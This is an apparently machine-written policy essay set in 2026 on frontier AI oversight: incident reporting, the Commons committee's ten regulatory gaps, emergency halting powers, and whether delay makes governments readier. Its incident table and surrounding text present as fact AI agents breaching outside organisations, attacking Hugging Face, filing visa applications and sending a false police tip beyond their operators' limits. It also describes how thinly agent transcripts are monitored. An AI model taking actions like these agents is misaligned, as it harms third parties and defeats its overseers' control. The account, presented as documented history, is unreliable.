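Between the EU's political deal in December 2023 and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026, the longest tasks models could complete on METR's scale went from minutes to about two working days. The powers are still useful, because a right to demand documents does not lapse as models improve, and a regulator needs to acquire it only once. The problem is that the strongest models are increasingly kept inside the companies.

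In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) set out what the companies have disclosed about how much of their work their models do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By the company's own ratings, its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the model evaluator Apollo Research, complain that each company discloses such figures when it likes and by its own metrics. They want the US institute to write a common standard for reporting to the government. Until one exists, officials who use their legal power to learn of a model will find out little about how much of the developer's work it has taken over.

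### How officials heard of the 2026 incidents

During 2026, agents under test got into outside organisations' systems, most seriously at Hugging Face in July. These incidents were the first real trial of the reporting arrangements, which did poorly.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
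| OpenAI's models interact with RubyGems | May | OpenAI did not send the EU the required report |
| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site | May and August | Anthropic told the government and disclosed the case in October |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
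| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

The EU had a legal duty that fitted the RubyGems case, but could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. California officials held that the same attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, and no federal law required anyone to report such incidents. GovAI adds that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, the companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

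In the Philadelphia case, police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed what its model had done. Legal reporting deadlines normally start when the company discovers an incident, so cutting California's from 15 days to 48 hours, as Governor Newsom's panel proposes, would have affected only the last week or two of the delay.

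Late discovery is not surprising given how little of the agents' activity anyone reads. Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitoring systems flag each week, or one in 2,000, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A stricter monitoring duty would probably reveal incidents sooner than a shorter deadline would.

Another gap is that governments outside California and the EU have to rely on the AI company, or on an ally's willingness to pass on a warning, to learn of an incident. OpenAI's agents got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company took months to detect and disclose the breach. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to a report linked in Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026). California's incident rule sends reports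 to the state's emergency office and the EU's sends them to European authorities, so neither is designed to alert the Australian government. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, said in October that a similar attack on the UK was "likely, if not inevitable".

The US government began to build a reporting system that month. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber-defence agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

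The agencies' main contribution is to define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. The agencies do not treat an attacker's manipulation of a model as the primary cause of a control incident. They also cover near misses, which they define as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

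The visa applications and Hugging Face would probably both count under that definition. The voluntary federal definition is much broader than California's binding one, under which loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The practices also include keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before resuming. These steps would make a company much easier to regulate, but Congress has not required them by law.

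GovAI wants the law to cover near misses and internal use, and to require independent investigation of the more serious cases. It also wants developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. The most contentious of its seven proposals is a pilot "safe harbor", which would give some legal protection for candid early reports. Hoefer explains that one is needed because a report showing which safeguard failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on incidents the company itself described to the attorney general. A safe harbor might have led OpenAI to describe them earlier, but it might also have weakened the case.

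### The Commons committee's ten gaps

British officials had no reporting law to test, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has described what else they lack. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and lists ten gaps:

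1. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are unacceptable.
2. Officials have no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, internal use and containment are too weak.
5. Developers need not prove that a model is safe before releasing it.
6. Nobody has to report incidents or near misses.
7. Officials cannot restrict or halt deployment.
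8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models anyone can download.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

MPs were already worried in 2024 that the institute might struggle to get models without the power to compel access, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted at the time. The institute said then that it would not call any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. This helps explain why the committee now wants a separate regulator. Under its plan, ministers accountable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. SCL adds that a material change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

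The committee argues that growth requires regulation, because businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. It calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this assumes that AI adds 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth every year, the top of the OECD's range. At the bottom of the range, 0.4 points, the gain would be roughly £120 billion. The committee may still be right about trust, but a £400 billion gain would depend on more than good regulation.

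A harder problem for the plan is that firms in the United States and China build most of the leading models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledges. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market or require access to it as a condition of sale, but it could not pause a training run in California unless the company agreed. A British law could therefore most readily close the second, third, fifth and sixth gaps.

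Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, which would be mid-January 2027. Ministers' position has moved in the meantime. In January 2026 they promised a "long-term, science-led approach" to AI risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), and a speaker in the Lords complained that the promised binding rules had stalled (Westminster Brief). On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that he wanted international agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and the public should be confident that AI stays out of the hands of bad actors.

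These guardrails cover much of the committee's list, but Burnham is seeking them through a "Manchester Compact" at a G20 summit in November 2027. For now, he has asked companies to cooperate. The committee had warned two weeks earlier that seeking international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The delay could matter soon, as Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

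### Whether halting powers would be premature

The main argument against giving officials the power to halt models now is that there is no agreed method for measuring catastrophic risk. A regulator might therefore stop a useful model for a bad reason, and a legal test written in 2026 might be wrong by 2028. The first gap the committee identified supports this objection. If Britain has not defined unacceptable risk, its regulator would have to define it while a company waited to release a product. Anthropic made much the same complaint about the Commerce Department's order in June.

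Some replies to the claim that it was too soon to legislate were too confident. In June 2026 a peer told the Lords that "we know exactly what we need to do" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but five months later the Commons committee was still asking ministers to define the harms. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier bill, gave Mission Local a better answer, that in national security "you don't wait for an attack" before planning the response. A halting power can go unused for years, and legislators can write its conditions more carefully when there is no emergency.

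California's proposal was clearly written to guard against misuse of the state's emergency power. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu's account, the state could order a halt only with strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the model. It would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger passes. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. The emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance. These limits address much of the concern that officials would act arbitrarily, but officials could still make mistakes that courts fail to correct, since a judge may understand the evidence no better than the regulator.

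Some in the industry support stronger government powers. On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed independent safety testing, with government authority to block models judged unsafe, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. He still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports his proposals and the response of critics, including Representative Greg Casar, who want an outright ban on systems too powerful to control. Amodei's distinction between blocking unsafe models and a general pause is sound, because blocking one model after a failed test does not give a rival government the lead. But his company has a commercial interest in rules that would bind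 competitors to steps it says it has already taken.

I think the objection is strongest as a point about order.

Regulators need evidence to issue an emergency order, and in the 2026 Hugging Face attack it came too late. The attack lasted about three days, and OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible a week after it ended. Even a regulator with full power to halt AI systems would not have known what to halt in time. Pistillo and colleagues similarly argue that officials cannot use emergency orders if they cannot see what happens inside companies.

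That is a reason to give governments the power to obtain information and the power to order a halt in the same legislation, as the Commons committee and Newsom's panel both propose. In OpenAI's case, an order after the first few serious losses of control could have stopped the tests until the company fixed its containment, though it would have come too late for the first victims.

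## Whether extra years made governments readier

In July 2026, few governments could both find out what was happening inside a frontier developer and stop it, and the usual remedy proposed for governments that aren't ready is more time. That September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. He thought the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if developers had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment (getting models to act reliably as people intend). He added that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing".

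Amodei thinks the pause campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn almost nothing about dangerous behaviour from that year's models. He does not count on quick legislation now, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time, so companies should set standards in parallel.

The years since 2023 are fair evidence about how governments use extra time, but poor evidence about alignment research. If three more years before advanced AI would bring better rules and more capable officials, slowing down is worth more than its benefit to research alone. It is worth less if policy merely shifts back and forth with elections and incidents, because the extra years could end when policy is in a bad state.

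### What a month of delay is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses and then resumes exactly the path it was on. If *w* is the risk it still runs during each month of the pause, *A* is the risk that lies ahead after it resumes, and *m* is the monthly rate at which research reduces risk, then a month of pause reduces total risk by roughly *mA* − *w*.

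The paper's starting values are 1.386 for *A*, 0.00235 for *w* and about 0.086 for *m*, which give a net reduction of 0.117 from the first month of a pause. An *A* of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a one-year pause would lower that to about 40%. If research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds exposure.

These inputs are assumptions and the model is about a laboratory, but it shows that people who argue about governments disagree about *m*, the rate at which officials learn. With so much danger ahead, even a fiftieth of the paper's rate would justify waiting. However, *m* could be negative for a government, because a new administration can cancel what the last one built.

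### Who expects time to help

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for slow AI progress. They reasoned that if AI became powerful gradually, safety researchers would understand the threat better, which might make their work several times more valuable. They thought it mattered more that concern would spread well beyond specialists, as it has with climate change, and might bring hundreds of times as much work on the problem. Concern did spread after 2022, but the industry's money and lobbying also grew.

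Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, wants governments to prepare now so that they can slow AI development if the evidence calls for it. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and he is fairly pessimistic about whether governments will manage it. Fist and Khan make a similar case in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They favour steps that would do little harm if the danger proves overblown, because preparation could later let AI advance faster at the same level of risk.

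Slowing AI progress is one way to get more time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the opposite, starting the period of rapid AI-driven progress earlier so that it is spread over more years and peaks at a lower rate. Institutions would then have longer to react, with better AI advice. This would help only if officials learn mainly from experience with strong models, as they arguably did in 2026.

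The forum post *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that a country that has paused once will find it easier to pause again, because the machinery will exist and people will have seen it work. Commenters compared this with Covid. One doubted that governments are as prepared for a pandemic now as in 2020, since opponents of the measures have had years to organise. Another replied that the American vaccine programme left a model to improve on. Both effects are plausible, and they suggest that experience helps later officials only if the public thinks the first attempt went well.

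### Who expects time to be wasted

Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026) that a pause would be a mistake even for people who care only about catastrophic risk. At present several private companies lead, democracies control most of the supply chain, and scarce computing power limits the speed of progress. He doubts that conditions would be as good after a pause. He also expects any pause that passes Congress to come from a coalition of people worried about jobs, energy and wealth, who would drop the difficult parts, such as an international treaty.

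A reply on the same forum, *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, objects that he treats a pause as a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures. This is a good objection if preparation accumulates, because a country that spent the pause building up testers and laws would draw from a better set. Leicht seems to accept that it does. He proposes starting with disclosure and reporting, using what officials learn to build a market for independent auditors, and only then designing targeted rules. He also thought the growth of state capacity was "going pretty well".

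Others blame politics more than a lack of time. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president called it a "Cold War playbook". If neither government wants to use the extra time, it will do little to make either readier.

How much time is on offer is also unclear. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how anyone would enforce it. At the end of November, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. If six more generations of models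 separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous point, as he supposes, the waits add up to 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for legislation would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to his "extra year or two", but only if every developer waited and none used the time to prepare a faster next step.

### Eleven steps and their causes

The record allows a rough estimate of whether officials learn. The table lists eleven steps, forward or back, with the most immediate documented cause of each. The last column rates how certain each attribution is.

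| Step | Direction | Nearest documented cause | How secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Forward | Earlier policy: the White House pledges | Fairly secure; rests on a Biden adviser's account |
| France opposes binding rules for general-purpose models, November 2023 | Back | Competition and lobbying, especially Mistral's | Fairly secure; the timing and public warnings fit |
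| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | Back | Lobbying | Weak; his veto message gives other reasons |
| Trump ends the federal reporting duty, January 2025 | Back | Election | Very secure |
| Paris summit drops the risk thresholds, February 2025 | Back | Competition for AI investment | Moderate; nobody has explained the omission |
| California enacts SB 53, September 2025 | Forward | Earlier policy: the California report | Secure |
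| Trump sets up voluntary model reviews, June 2026 | Forward | New capability: Mythos | Fairly secure; changes of staff may also have mattered |
| EU postpones its high-risk rules, July 2026 | Back | Earlier policy left unfinished: late standards and regulators | Moderate; lobbying pushed the same way |
| Commission gains enforcement powers, August 2026 | Forward | Earlier policy: the 2024 timetable | Very secure |
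| Newsom orders plans for stronger rules, September 2026 | Forward | Incidents: the summer's break-ins | Secure |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Forward | Incidents | Weak; rests mostly on timing |

France's change of mind came a year before Trump's election, and Kraus traces it to a fear of missing out that spread after ChatGPT. Google's managers declared a "code red" and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. President Macron had been courting start-ups since 2017. Europeans were also becoming more optimistic about AI before Trump returned. In Ipsos polls, optimism about the net benefits of AI products rose by ten points in both France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, and by four in the United States, though Kraus notes that other polls still found considerable concern.

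He also shows that the G7 was mostly enthusiastic about AI from 2016, turned cautious in 2023 and returned to enthusiasm in 2025. Over that decade, the caution of 2023 looks like the exception. This favours the view that policy swings back and forth, though the earlier enthusiasm was about much weaker systems.

The election probably had more influence than its single row in the table shows. Kraus thinks leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump had a reason not to press for AI rules he disliked, so the election may also have contributed to the later European steps.

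The evidence that Mythos influenced policy goes beyond timing. Cameron reports that the model partly inspired the draft order that Trump abandoned in May. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, a newsletter on AI policy, describes a reset in Washington as powerful newcomers noticed the risks for the first time. Ball had long feared that a vivid demonstration of danger would make policymakers panic and regulate too strictly. The voluntary scheme in June suggested that this fear was mistaken, but the directive against Anthropic ten days later partly supported it.

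### What the table can show

None of the six forward steps came from an election, and competition or lobbying was the most direct cause of three of the five backward ones. These counts are weak evidence, since a different choice of steps would change them. The November 2026 midterms may also lead to the first forward step caused by an election. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres that day, according to Crowell & Moring, but Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier models.

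Incidents explain why officials acted in 2026, but some of them could act usefully because of work done in earlier years. Newsom's first panel took about nine months to produce its report, and Ziosi and colleagues trace SB 53's whole approach to that report. His second panel, which had that law to amend, took two months. Britain's institute could examine Mythos before release in spring 2026 because it had spent more than two years hiring testers and winning companies' trust.

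Without that preparation, the Commerce Department improvised its directive against Anthropic. While the models were off, a commenter on the forum post called the episode a pause and predicted that nobody would use it to do anything of value for safety. The episode led to no new safety test, at least in public.

This is decent evidence that earlier work helps, but weaker evidence that more years make for better rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defended waiting by arguing that laws written in 2023 and 2024 might well have burdened companies and missed the real dangers. The two California bills suggest the opposite, since the 2025 law missed the Hugging Face attack and the 2024 bill would probably have caught it. Lawmakers had an expert report by 2025, but companies had also had another year to lobby.

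### Readiness against a moving target

In a March 2026 essay, Leicht was pleased with the growth of state capacity, but in another that November he wrote that AI was already moving too fast for institutions to keep up. These views can both be true if he was judging capacity by itself in March and relative to the models in November.

California took about fifteen months from the veto of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect. By the British institute's figures, downloadable models recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, less than half that time. The comparison is rough, but if the gap holds, a legislature that starts work when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model will finish after downloadable models have it too, even at California's speed.

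Rules also become outdated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computation when it answers, not only when it trains, which undermines thresholds based on training computation. A government that finished its rule in 2024 and did not update it would have been less ready by 2026.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, adds that slowing or steering development needs much the same infrastructure as halting it. Officials have to be able to monitor training within their borders and, for restraint to last, verify what other countries are doing. Since 2023, governments have mostly built systems for disclosure and incident reporting, which do not let officials monitor training. The closest American attempt, Biden's requirement to report large computing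 clusters, ended in January 2025.

Governments' task may also grow suddenly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards officials would have to control its use as well as further training.

A deeper difficulty with using these years as evidence is that models improved quickly during them, while Amodei is asking for years of slow improvement. At a slower pace, officials' tests and thresholds would stay current for longer, so more of what they learned would remain useful. There might also be fewer shocks like Mythos, which have prompted much of the action since April. Incidents would continue as people found new uses for existing models, but the pressure on ministers to act could ease before they had finished the work.

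### What would separate time from politics

Trump took office in January 2025, the only change of US administration in this period. Every federal policy since then has been his, so the effect of time cannot be separated from the effect of the president in the federal record. Comparing governments at the same date helps a little. California moved forward in 2025 while the federal government moved back, so the date alone did not decide policy. But the two were not independent, since federal inaction was one of the arguments for a state law.

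Places that had no election or shock would be better evidence. SB 53 is the best example of progress, because neither a new governor nor a break-in prompted it. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which arrived on schedule, are another. Colorado moved backward with no change of government. Its governor, Jared Polis, signed a major state AI law in 2024, and by the following summer he was supporting a federal moratorium on such laws, according to Kraus.

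Rules that survive a change of government would show that governments had become readier in a lasting way. Britain's AI Security Institute has survived a change of ruling party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026, and its budget has grown, but it has no statute that a new government could repeal. South Korea passed an AI law shortly before it elected a new president in June 2025, so researchers could test whether the law has lasted by comparing what it first required with what officials now enforce.

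California's change of governor in January 2027 will be a weak test of whether readiness lasts when leaders change, because Becerra belongs to Newsom's party and has promised to go further. The federal test comes in January 2029, when the next president takes office. If that president dislikes Trump's review scheme but keeps it, or if Congress has by then put its main parts into law, the extra years will have produced some readiness that doesn't depend on who is in office.
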